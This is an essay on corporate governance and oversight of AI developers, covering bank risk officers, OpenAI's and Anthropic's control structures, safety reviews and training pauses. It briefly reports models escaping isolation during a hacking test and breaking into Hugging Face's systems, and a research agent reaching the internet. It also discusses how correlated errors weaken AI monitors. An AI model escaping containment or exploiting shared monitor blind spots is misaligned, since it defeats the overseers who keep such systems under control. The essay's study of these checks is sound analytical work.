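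Aebi, Sabato and Schmid's *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) found that banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most standard measures of good governance showed no benefit, and some were associated with worse results.

The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin reached a much less favourable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017). They studied 157 American banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that banks with chief risk officers increased their holdings of new, complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset or event). They suggest two reasons. Many risk officers partly shared the traders' goals and saw their job as raising returns within the rules, so they helped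 banks to take more risk efficiently. Trading managers may also have policed themselves less once a specialist was responsible for risk, which is the problem of relaxed reviewers.

Derivatives can reduce risk as well as increase it, so larger holdings do not prove that these banks were less safe. The results are also compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because Pernell and her colleagues tested what happens when a bank creates the post, while the risk-management index also scores the officer's standing. Together, the studies suggest that appointing a risk officer does little by itself and that the officer's rank, pay and reporting line matter more.

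### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank in California failed in March 2023 after a run by its depositors. Its chief risk officer had left the role in April 2022, and the bank had no replacement until late December. During those eight months, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate by four percentage points. Higher rates reduce the value of existing bonds, and the bank owned many. By the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on bonds that it planned to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

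The Federal Reserve's rule required the parent company to have a chief risk officer but set no deadline for filling a vacancy. None of the five conditions can hold while the post is vacant.

The vacancy was probably more a symptom than the cause. The bank had bought most of the bonds before the risk officer left, and it had been breaching its own limits on interest-rate risk for years. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, in April 2022 managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would keep their money there, which lowered the measured risk without making the bank safer. The bank also removed protection against rising rates. A strong risk officer might have fought both decisions but would still have inherited the bonds.

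The board paid some attention to risk, since its risk committee met 18 times in 2022. Supervisors had also raised many concerns, and 31 of their findings were still open when the bank failed, but they had acted too slowly to force a change. The bank had about $209 billion in assets. The OCC did not supervise it, but a national bank of that size would fall below the OCC's proposed $700 billion threshold for heightened standards.

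### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse had risk officers, risk limits and committees in March 2021, when it lost about $5.5 billion on a single client, Archegos Capital Management. Archegos, a private investment firm in New York, had used borrowed money to make large bets on a few stocks. When their prices fell, Archegos could not pay, and the shares that Credit Suisse had to sell did not cover the debt. The bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in 2020.

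The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board and published its report in July 2021. It found that Archegos had repeatedly exceeded its risk limits and that staff in both the business and the risk department knew. They let the business keep negotiating with Archegos instead of demanding enough collateral, money or securities that a borrower hands over as protection. In the weeks before the collapse, the bank returned $2.4 billion to Archegos under the existing terms.

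Junior risk staff knew about the problem in time to act, but senior executives did not learn how serious it was until days before the default. The bank's rules allowed staff to object, but breaching a limit had few consequences. The business unit's head of risk had previously managed the bank's relationship with Archegos, which made an independent view less likely. Paul, Weiss found no fraud or illegal conduct, but described people who failed to use the powers they had, so a legal right to escalate would not have been enough.

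### HBOS

HBOS was a large British bank that grew quickly in the early 2000s and needed a rescue in 2008. Paul Moore, its former head of group regulatory risk, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board about the bank's aggressive sales culture, and that the chief executive, James Crosby, had dismissed him in late 2004 for doing so. Moore's replacement came from sales and had not worked as a risk manager.

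HBOS denied dismissing Moore for his warnings and said it had reorganised his department. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated at the time and rejected his account. Moore settled his legal claim in 2005 on terms that kept him from speaking publicly, so outsiders heard nothing for several years.

If Moore was right, the missing condition was protection against dismissal. Replacing him with a sales manager would also have deprived the office of its independent view, whatever the reason he left. But his warnings were mainly about sales to ordinary customers, while the bank's largest losses came from lending to companies, and its dependence on short-term funding left it exposed. The case is therefore weak evidence that keeping Moore would have saved HBOS. It is better evidence that his colleagues had an incentive to stay quiet, because anyone else with a warning had seen him replaced by a sales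 manager.

### Blurred responsibility and the 2020 revision

In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised the three lines for giving banks a false sense of security. Banks had blurred the boundaries between the lines, so it was unclear who was responsible for a bad decision. Front-line staff brought in the revenue and had higher status than the people meant to challenge them.

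Arndorfer and Minto's *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions* (2015) adds that second-line staff often lack both independence and expertise. A risk analyst may have to question a product that only its inventors fully understand, and may hope to get a better-paid job with them later. Arndorfer and Minto propose treating supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, with closer contact between them and the bank's internal auditors. This would give the internal lines outside support, but it would also add another group that the others could leave the work to.

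The Institute of Internal Auditors, which had helped popularise the scheme, revised it in 2020. It dropped the words "of defence" and described the lines as roles instead of fixed departments. Managers are responsible for reaching the organisation's goals and controlling the risks. Specialists in the second line help and challenge them. Internal audit stays independent of management and answers to the board.

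This reasonably answers the complaint about blurred responsibility, because it makes clear that managers cannot hand their risks to someone else, but it does much less about power. The revised model treats second-line specialists as part of management and lets an organisation combine their role with first-line work. That may suit a small firm, but in a bank it could recreate the arrangement at Credit Suisse, where a former relationship manager oversaw the risk from his former client.

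### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed applying the three lines of defence model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would be the first line, responsible for the risks of the systems they build. Specialists in risk management, law and compliance would be the second line, advising and challenging the first. Internal audit, the third line, would examine both and report to the board.

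Schuett expects three benefits. A company that assigns every risk to someone is more likely to notice risks that nobody covers. For example, one team may test a model for dangerous knowledge and another may guard it against theft, while neither considers what the model could do with access to the company's own computers. Auditors may also find official practices that don't work in reality. Finally, the board gets a source of information besides the executives it is supposed to oversee.

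He does not present the model as sufficient, and he acknowledges that evidence for its effectiveness is thin. His later paper, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, lists limits that apply particularly to the third line. Audits slow work down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and auditing depends on people who can recognise bad practices.

The last limit is more serious for AI than for banking. A bank can check a risk officer's forecasts against decades of defaults and daily market prices, yet the forecasts still go wrong. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than any before them. If the science of testing such systems is faulty, all three lines may rely on the same faulty test, which would be a common-cause failure.

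Schuett's proposal is therefore strongest against honest mistakes and confusion about who does what. It would give an AI developer's board better information, but this helps only if the directors are willing to use it and able to overrule the chief executive. Banks adopted these structures under pressure from supervisors who could inspect them and order changes. An AI company that adopts the three lines voluntarily can let its chief executive choose the risk officer, set her pay and dismiss her.

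## Who can dismiss whom in an AGI developer

In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive can dismiss almost everyone else, including the people who check him. A company can change this arrangement in its charter, the founding document that sets out who votes on what. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done so, letting a body not chosen by ordinary investors appoint most or all of the directors. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns.

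The table shows who held formal control in late 2026. The checkers in the third column include the people who oversee management and the safety staff who work for it.

| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can dismiss the checkers | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove | The Foundation's board for its safety committee, and management for safety staff | The Foundation's board, within its agreements with two attorneys general |
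| Anthropic | The company's board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove | The trustees for one another, and management for safety staff | Several bodies together, with a route for founders and employees to overrule the trust |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | Alphabet and the unit's management | Alphabet |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | SpaceX and the unit's management | SpaceX |

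### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and owns 26% of it. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The Foundation holds these powers through a special class of shares, which only its board can decide to give up. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment on appointing and removing directors, according to the state government's news service, Delaware News (2025).

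The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. After an internal review, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on release, unless the committee steps in.

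If Altman ignored the committee's order to halt, the committee could not dismiss him, but the company's board could. If that board refused, the Foundation's board could replace the company's directors with people who would dismiss him.

This sequence is less reassuring when the same people sit on both boards. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. Bret Taylor chairs both. If the company's directors had already decided to back Altman, the Foundation's directors would mostly be reviewing their own decision. The overlap also worries Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, who told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

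One advantage of the overlap is that a director who attends the company's board meetings hears about its plans early, whereas a completely separate Foundation board might learn of a risky release from the news. OpenAI has tried to get some of this early access while keeping some independence. The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded a non-profit that works on the same problem. The Foundation says he joins its board and the safety committee, and will be a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can therefore hear the company's discussions without having to defend its decisions as his own.

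Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. His appointment gives the committee more expertise and probably a more independent view. But it is a committee of the Foundation's board, and boards ordinarily choose their committees' members, so directors who also sit on the company's board could presumably remove him from it.

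### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, although one of those four seats requires additional approval. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted that the trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026.

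The seven co-founders have the other main power. They jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. All the ordinary shares together carry 49.9%, so the founders would win even if every public shareholder voted against them.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. If 60% of ordinary votes favour a proposal, for example, 60% of the founders' votes count for it too, and it passes. The founders' share disappears once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

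Anthropic's trustees could dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, only through the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic states in its filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would need to choose directors willing to dismiss him. If the other three directors supported him, all four directors chosen by the trustees would have to vote for dismissal. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, hold two of those three seats.

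A single vacancy can change this balance. A director chosen by the trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie. He could not do so if he had a conflict of interest, so he probably could not have used this vote to save his own job, but he could have used it to settle a dispute about a dangerous model.

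Management cannot dismiss the trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and that the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. In November 2026 one seat was empty, and the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. The founders helped to select the first trustees. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

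Neither the trust nor OpenAI's Foundation gives an ordinary safety researcher much direct protection. If her manager dismisses her for an inconvenient test result, the trustees or the committee may never hear about the result.

### How Anthropic's trust can lose its power

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes the original arrangement. Most changes to the trust would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without them. The designers included this override because the structure was an experiment.

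Outsiders had trouble judging how easy this would be. The charter contained no way around the trustees' consent, so loops inferred that the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October 2026. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that shareholders might not need to use the override. Trustees have a reason not to anger investors if they expect to lose their powers for it.

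Anthropic's public offering changed who has the most power over the company. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of it, but their shares carry no general vote. Anthropic also created a class of shares for employees, who can vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

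If he is right, the trustees now face less of a threat from investors and a greater one from the people they are supposed to check. The founders include the chief executive, and the employees work for him. OpenAI's staff have shown that employees may turn against a board that removes a popular chief executive.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet can dismiss DeepMind's head as it can the manager of any other division. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of its votes through shares with ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one.

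xAI is part of SpaceX, whose founder and chief executive is Elon Musk. SpaceX has two classes of shares that give him significant voting power, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Either parent could set up a strong safety office inside its AI unit, and could also close it.

### November 2023

In 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the commercial company, and investors had no vote on who those directors were. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

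Over the next few days, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board replaced one interim chief executive with another. Microsoft offered Altman a job and said it would hire colleagues who followed him. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

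The directors reversed the dismissal because they might soon have controlled a company with almost no staff. No court had overturned it, and nobody disputed that the board had the legal power to make it.

Microsoft's offer mattered so much because employees with a good job waiting could be less sure that their colleagues would leave and still gain by leaving themselves. Suppose an employee values her job at 100 units if most of her colleagues stay and at 20 if most of them leave. If her best outside job is worth 40, she gains by leaving only if she thinks the chance that most of them will leave is above 75%. If Microsoft offers everyone a job worth 70, the threshold falls to 37.5%. Each new signature on the letter raises her estimate of that chance, so a walkout that seemed unlikely on Friday can seem almost certain by Monday. But signing the letter was much easier than leaving, so some of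 the 700 who signed might have stayed.

The staff had other reasons to want Altman back. Many trusted him more than a board they hardly knew. Many also stood to lose money, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### Weak power or bad judgement

Some people conclude from these events that the formal power to dismiss a chief executive achieves little without allies. A board can end his contract, but it still needs engineers to keep working, a supplier to provide computing power and investors to pay for it. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, as Justice Department officials had in March 2004, but the employees were defending the chief executive against the board overseeing him.

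Others blame this particular board. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new directors and reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected their decision to destabilise the company. A board with written evidence, a permanent successor ready and a clear public explanation might have kept many more employees on its side.

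Preparation, however, could have given Altman time to stop the board. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in a 2024 interview that they had kept the plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to undermine it. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors later testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them. If their account is right, the board lacked timely knowledge, one of the five conditions, long before it lacked outside support. Directors who get most of their information from the chief executive will struggle to build a convincing case against him.

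The two explanations are compatible, because winning allies was one of the main things the board did badly. But secrecy does not explain why the directors offered so little evidence after Friday, when Altman already knew he had been dismissed. They could have published examples or briefed senior staff, but for several days they did neither in any detail. Better conduct would probably have improved their chances, though it might not have been enough against another employer willing to hire the entire staff.

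The episode is an imperfect test of a safety check. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to the dismissal, while Fried and Reiter say it was apparently at least partly about safety. If the directors had objected to a specific dangerous model and shown employees the test results, some employees might have agreed with them.

OpenAI's present structure lets the safety committee halt a release without removing Altman. Employees would have less reason to revolt over a halted release, and a delay of a few weeks is easier to defend than a dismissal. But the structure does nothing to keep employees from leaving if the Foundation ever has to dismiss the company's leadership.

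### "Ben & Jerry's risk"

Critics of bodies such as the Foundation and the trust usually expect them to do too little, because their members face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that such bodies may also do too much, and their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel, because they considered sales there inconsistent with the mission. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever shares.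 In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business the rights it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the directors' decision led to the outcome they had wanted to prevent. Unilever separated its ice-cream business from the rest of the company in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The 2023 board nearly made the investors' stakes worthless, and several safety-minded researchers then left to start competing companies. The board may therefore have made AI development less safe by its own standards. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring does little to reduce the risk of a repeat. They prefer Anthropic's override, which they call a "kill switch", because trustees who know that shareholders can remove them are less likely to provoke a disastrous fight. They wrote before the public offering gave the founders their special share.

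Only three companies have had such guardians, so two bad outcomes are weak evidence of how often the arrangement fails. The claim that OpenAI became less safe also depends on a guess about what would have happened under a different chief executive. The founders of these companies gave the guardians power so that they could sometimes act against investors. A loss to investors therefore does not by itself show that the guardians failed.

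The Ben & Jerry's case is more useful as a warning about tactics, because its directors could announce a decision but could not carry it out once Unilever resisted. OpenAI's board was in much the same position by the Monday after it dismissed Altman. A kill switch reduces the danger of such fights by making the guardians more cautious, but that caution also makes them less likely to block dangerous plans. Suppose they would object to ten plans, six of which are dangerous, and fear of removal makes them drop half their objections at random. On average, they would avoid two needless fights and let three dangerous plans through.

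### Entrenchment by charter

Entrenching a rule makes it harder to change than an ordinary decision. *Trump v. Slaughter* left Congress little room to entrench rules that protect agency heads from dismissal, but no constitutional rule stops a company from protecting the people who check its decisions. Its charter could, for example, let only the trustees dismiss the head of safety, and only for neglect or misconduct.

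*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) proposes that AI companies create independent bodies with funding that the company cannot take back, and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. They criticise the one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees. The chief executive cannot dismiss a trustee, but trustees have less security than FTC commissioners had before *Slaughter* because they need their colleagues' votes every year.

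But whoever controls the charter can undo these protections. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI's company and Anthropic, normally requires the board to propose an amendment and shareholders to approve it. Holders of a special class of shares get a separate vote if the amendment would harm that class's rights. The Foundation and the trust can therefore block an amendment that would remove their shares from the charter. This doesn't protect against a Foundation board that decides to give up its shares, or against people who gain control of the trust. Requiring several bodies to approve a change adds little if the same people control them all.

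OpenAI changed its structure less than two years after the crisis, under the board that replaced the one that dismissed Altman. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mainly handing out charitable grants, with little control over the business, and that the settlement with the attorneys general is stronger. xAI gave up its public commitment more easily. It began as a Nevada benefit corporation and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

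An American president has strong powers to dismiss his subordinates, but he cannot amend the Constitution or stay in office by changing who elects him. An AGI developer's chief executive may have weaker formal powers but belong to the group that can change them. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is one of seven people who share the founders' vote, so he would need at least three of the others to form a majority of the group.

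## Safety reviews and rival teams in an AGI developer

Even a chief executive who is hard to fire may have to let others examine a new model before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the reviews that the company's models must now pass.

### From research to staff use to release

OpenAI develops and releases a model in three stages. In the research stage, it trains and tests the model on computers cut off from the internet. Staff then use the model for real work outside that environment, and finally OpenAI releases it to the public. Before entering the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if there isn't enough evidence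 that the model is safe.

Moving to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. In July, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of the main developers, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urged OpenAI to evaluate these risks before broad internal use, not afterwards. The new review appears to address that criticism.

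Such a review can still miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. While a limited number of staff were using the model, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A full safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, remains an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

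Writing a safety case forces a team to state the claims it relies on. If the team claims that a model can't leave its sealed environment, a critic can ask who tried to get it out and for how long. But when the team that wants to proceed also writes the case, the review's value depends heavily on whether the reviewer can refuse approval.

### Who can waive a review

The table sorts OpenAI's steps into the earlier categories of informing, consulting and obtaining consent. OpenAI does not use these labels itself.

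| Step | What has to happen | Kind of duty | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a frontier training run | Staff document the evidence that it is safe | Informing, unless someone has to approve the document | Management |
| Research to staff use | Safety review of the model and its safeguards | Consent for the research team, consultation for the head | Management |
| Staff use to release | A further review, with outside testing of the most capable models | The same, but the Foundation's safety committee can order a halt | Management, unless the committee steps in |
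| Release of a frontier model | The company publishes its test results | Informing | Management, within the law |
| Failure of a safeguard | Any employee can propose telling the public | Informing | The Safety Advisory Group, if staff disagree |

A safety review can constrain a researcher much more than it constrains her chief executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The group consists of senior staff from different departments, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. The policy therefore allows the chief executive to reject the group's advice, but a project manager who ignores the group violates the policy. The Future of Life Institute recommended ending the leadership's power to override the group.

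The Foundation board's committee is the only reviewer in the table that does not answer to management. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval. The committee can halt a release, but this power is weaker than a true right of approval, which would make every release wait for the committee's signature. Under a power to halt, a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, even if nobody told it about the problem.

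Management can also rewrite the rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The update was probably necessary, but management can use the same power to replace rules it finds inconvenient, much as a president can revoke an executive order.

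### Anthropic's 14-day delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Amodei had also discussed a delay of 60 days or more, but argued that even a short one prevents the fastest feedback loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. The delay also gives human researchers time to study the new model first.

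This compulsory delay is stronger than advice but weaker than a veto. Nobody has to approve anything on day 15, so a researcher who finds a problem in the first two weeks still has to persuade someone to act on it. But unlike OpenAI's reviews, the delay doesn't depend on anyone recognising a danger in advance. It also helps reviewers meet the first of the five conditions, which is having knowledge in time.

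Amodei announced the pledge himself, and a leader's promise restrains him only if breaking it would hurt him. Outsiders could learn from the news that Anthropic had broken a promise about a release, but they cannot easily see which model its researchers used on day 10.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest model intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level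 of cyber capability in its framework.

The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. A research agent had reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after 2.5 hours. OpenAI now has a central switch that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but it would not have shortened the time people spent deciding.

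Management appears to have ordered both pauses. eWeek reports that the chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, explained the August changes to reporters. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended a pause, and the Foundation's committee may have pressed for one in private, but neither had to overrule a reluctant chief executive in public. Between the two pauses, Sam Altman told staff he was open to a voluntary pause with rival developers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the security disclosures.

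Rules written in advance may still have helped, because a safety researcher could point to the company's own text instead of relying on her opinion. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model by September 11.

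The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work after a serious failure. They say little about whether anyone could stop work that Altman wanted to continue. Suppose a company with a truly independent check would pause 90% of the time after such an incident, and a company with only a cautious chief executive would pause 80% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and then sees a pause, should put the probability of an independent check at

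0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53,

or about 53%, barely more than before. The percentages are invented, but any similar pair gives much the same answer. A case in which reviewers blocked a release over Altman's objection would be far more informative, because a company without an independent check would hardly ever produce one.

### Teams that do not last

A safety team can act as a rival office if it has its own goals, would gain something by finding a flaw, and lasts long enough to use what it knows.

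OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a goal of solving the problem in four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the researchers more deeply into its other research to meet its safety goals.

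OpenAI created a second team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving its six or seven members to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. OpenAI described the team's closure as a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. The team was meant to help employees and the public understand the company's mission and did not review models, so closing it did not remove a check on releases.

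A third team, Preparedness, tests models for dangerous abilities. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Whether the team still exists matters more than the Mission Alignment case, because the Safety Advisory Group depends on test results to know what to object to.

OpenAI's explanation for dissolving the Superalignment team has some merit. A safety researcher who sits with the engineers hears about a risky design the week someone proposes it, while a separate team may not hear until the model is finished. She may also get small changes made more easily. But her manager is then responsible for the product's deadline, and her colleagues are waiting for her to finish. Spreading safety staff across a company tends to make them better informed but less independent, so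 it works better for catching honest mistakes than for resisting a determined company head.

The cases show that management could disband a prominent safety team, and end the promises made to it, without outside permission. Researchers probably take that into account when deciding how hard to push an objection. The cases don't prove that management wanted to silence anyone, because reorganisations are common in young companies and OpenAI has also dissolved or merged teams that had nothing to do with safety.

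One arrangement at OpenAI is closer to a real rivalry. Groups of its strongest models continually try to escape from the sealed research environment. Each attacker's task is to escape, so it has no reason to leave the search for gaps to others. This resembles the mock attacks that Matthew Bunn recommended for nuclear sites. However, it tests the environment's security and does not test management's decision to go ahead with a model.

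### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

People cannot read everything that AI agents do. OpenAI has used 10,000 of them at once on a single mathematical problem, and people don't individually check many of the actions agents take in training. Developers therefore use AI to check what agents do. At OpenAI, staff who use its coding assistant generally have to turn on an automatic reviewer that examines risky actions and sends them back to the user.

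Adding AI reviewers is cheap, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Elliot Kim and three colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one widely used set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

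Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more similar errors. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them. Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, likewise found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A reviewer from the same family as the model under review may therefore share its blind spots and score it too generously.

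Extra copies of the same model would add little, like the extra reviewers with a shared weakness in the earlier example. A model from another company should help somewhat, though less than one might expect, and a developer may not want to show unreleased work to a competitor's system. Giving reviewers different information may be more practical. One could see only the agent's actions and another only its stated plan, and people could examine a random sample of the cases that both approved.

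These studies mostly used older models and test questions with known answers, so 60% is not a reliable estimate of how often today's reviewers would overlook the same dangerous model. A developer could measure the rate for its own reviewers by planting faults, as an agency could with its human reviewers.

### Copying independent agencies

Legal researcher Nicholas Caputo (2024) compared AI developers with government agencies in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare. He argued that developers need independent checks both on the board and among the staff. OpenAI's 2023 board crisis had convinced him that a board alone is not a sufficient check.

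OpenAI's Preparedness team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided which cases to send to the leadership and the board. The leadership appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. Nothing in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework protected them from removal. If the team found a danger, the group could dismiss it and recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to restrain the chief executive, but it got its information from people he had chosen.

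Caputo proposed four changes:

- The board would have to ratify appointments to the safety groups.
- Their members would have protection against removal.
- A separate fund, which would not depend on the company's growth, would pay for their work.
- They would report directly to the board.

His models were agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission. A Federal Reserve governor's term lasts 14 years, longer than OpenAI has existed.

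He accepted that this would slow a developer down and use money that could go towards beneficial products. He thought these drawbacks were easier to justify in a company than in government, because a president is at least supposed to serve the public, while a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good that its charter promises. He also thought outside regulation would still be necessary.

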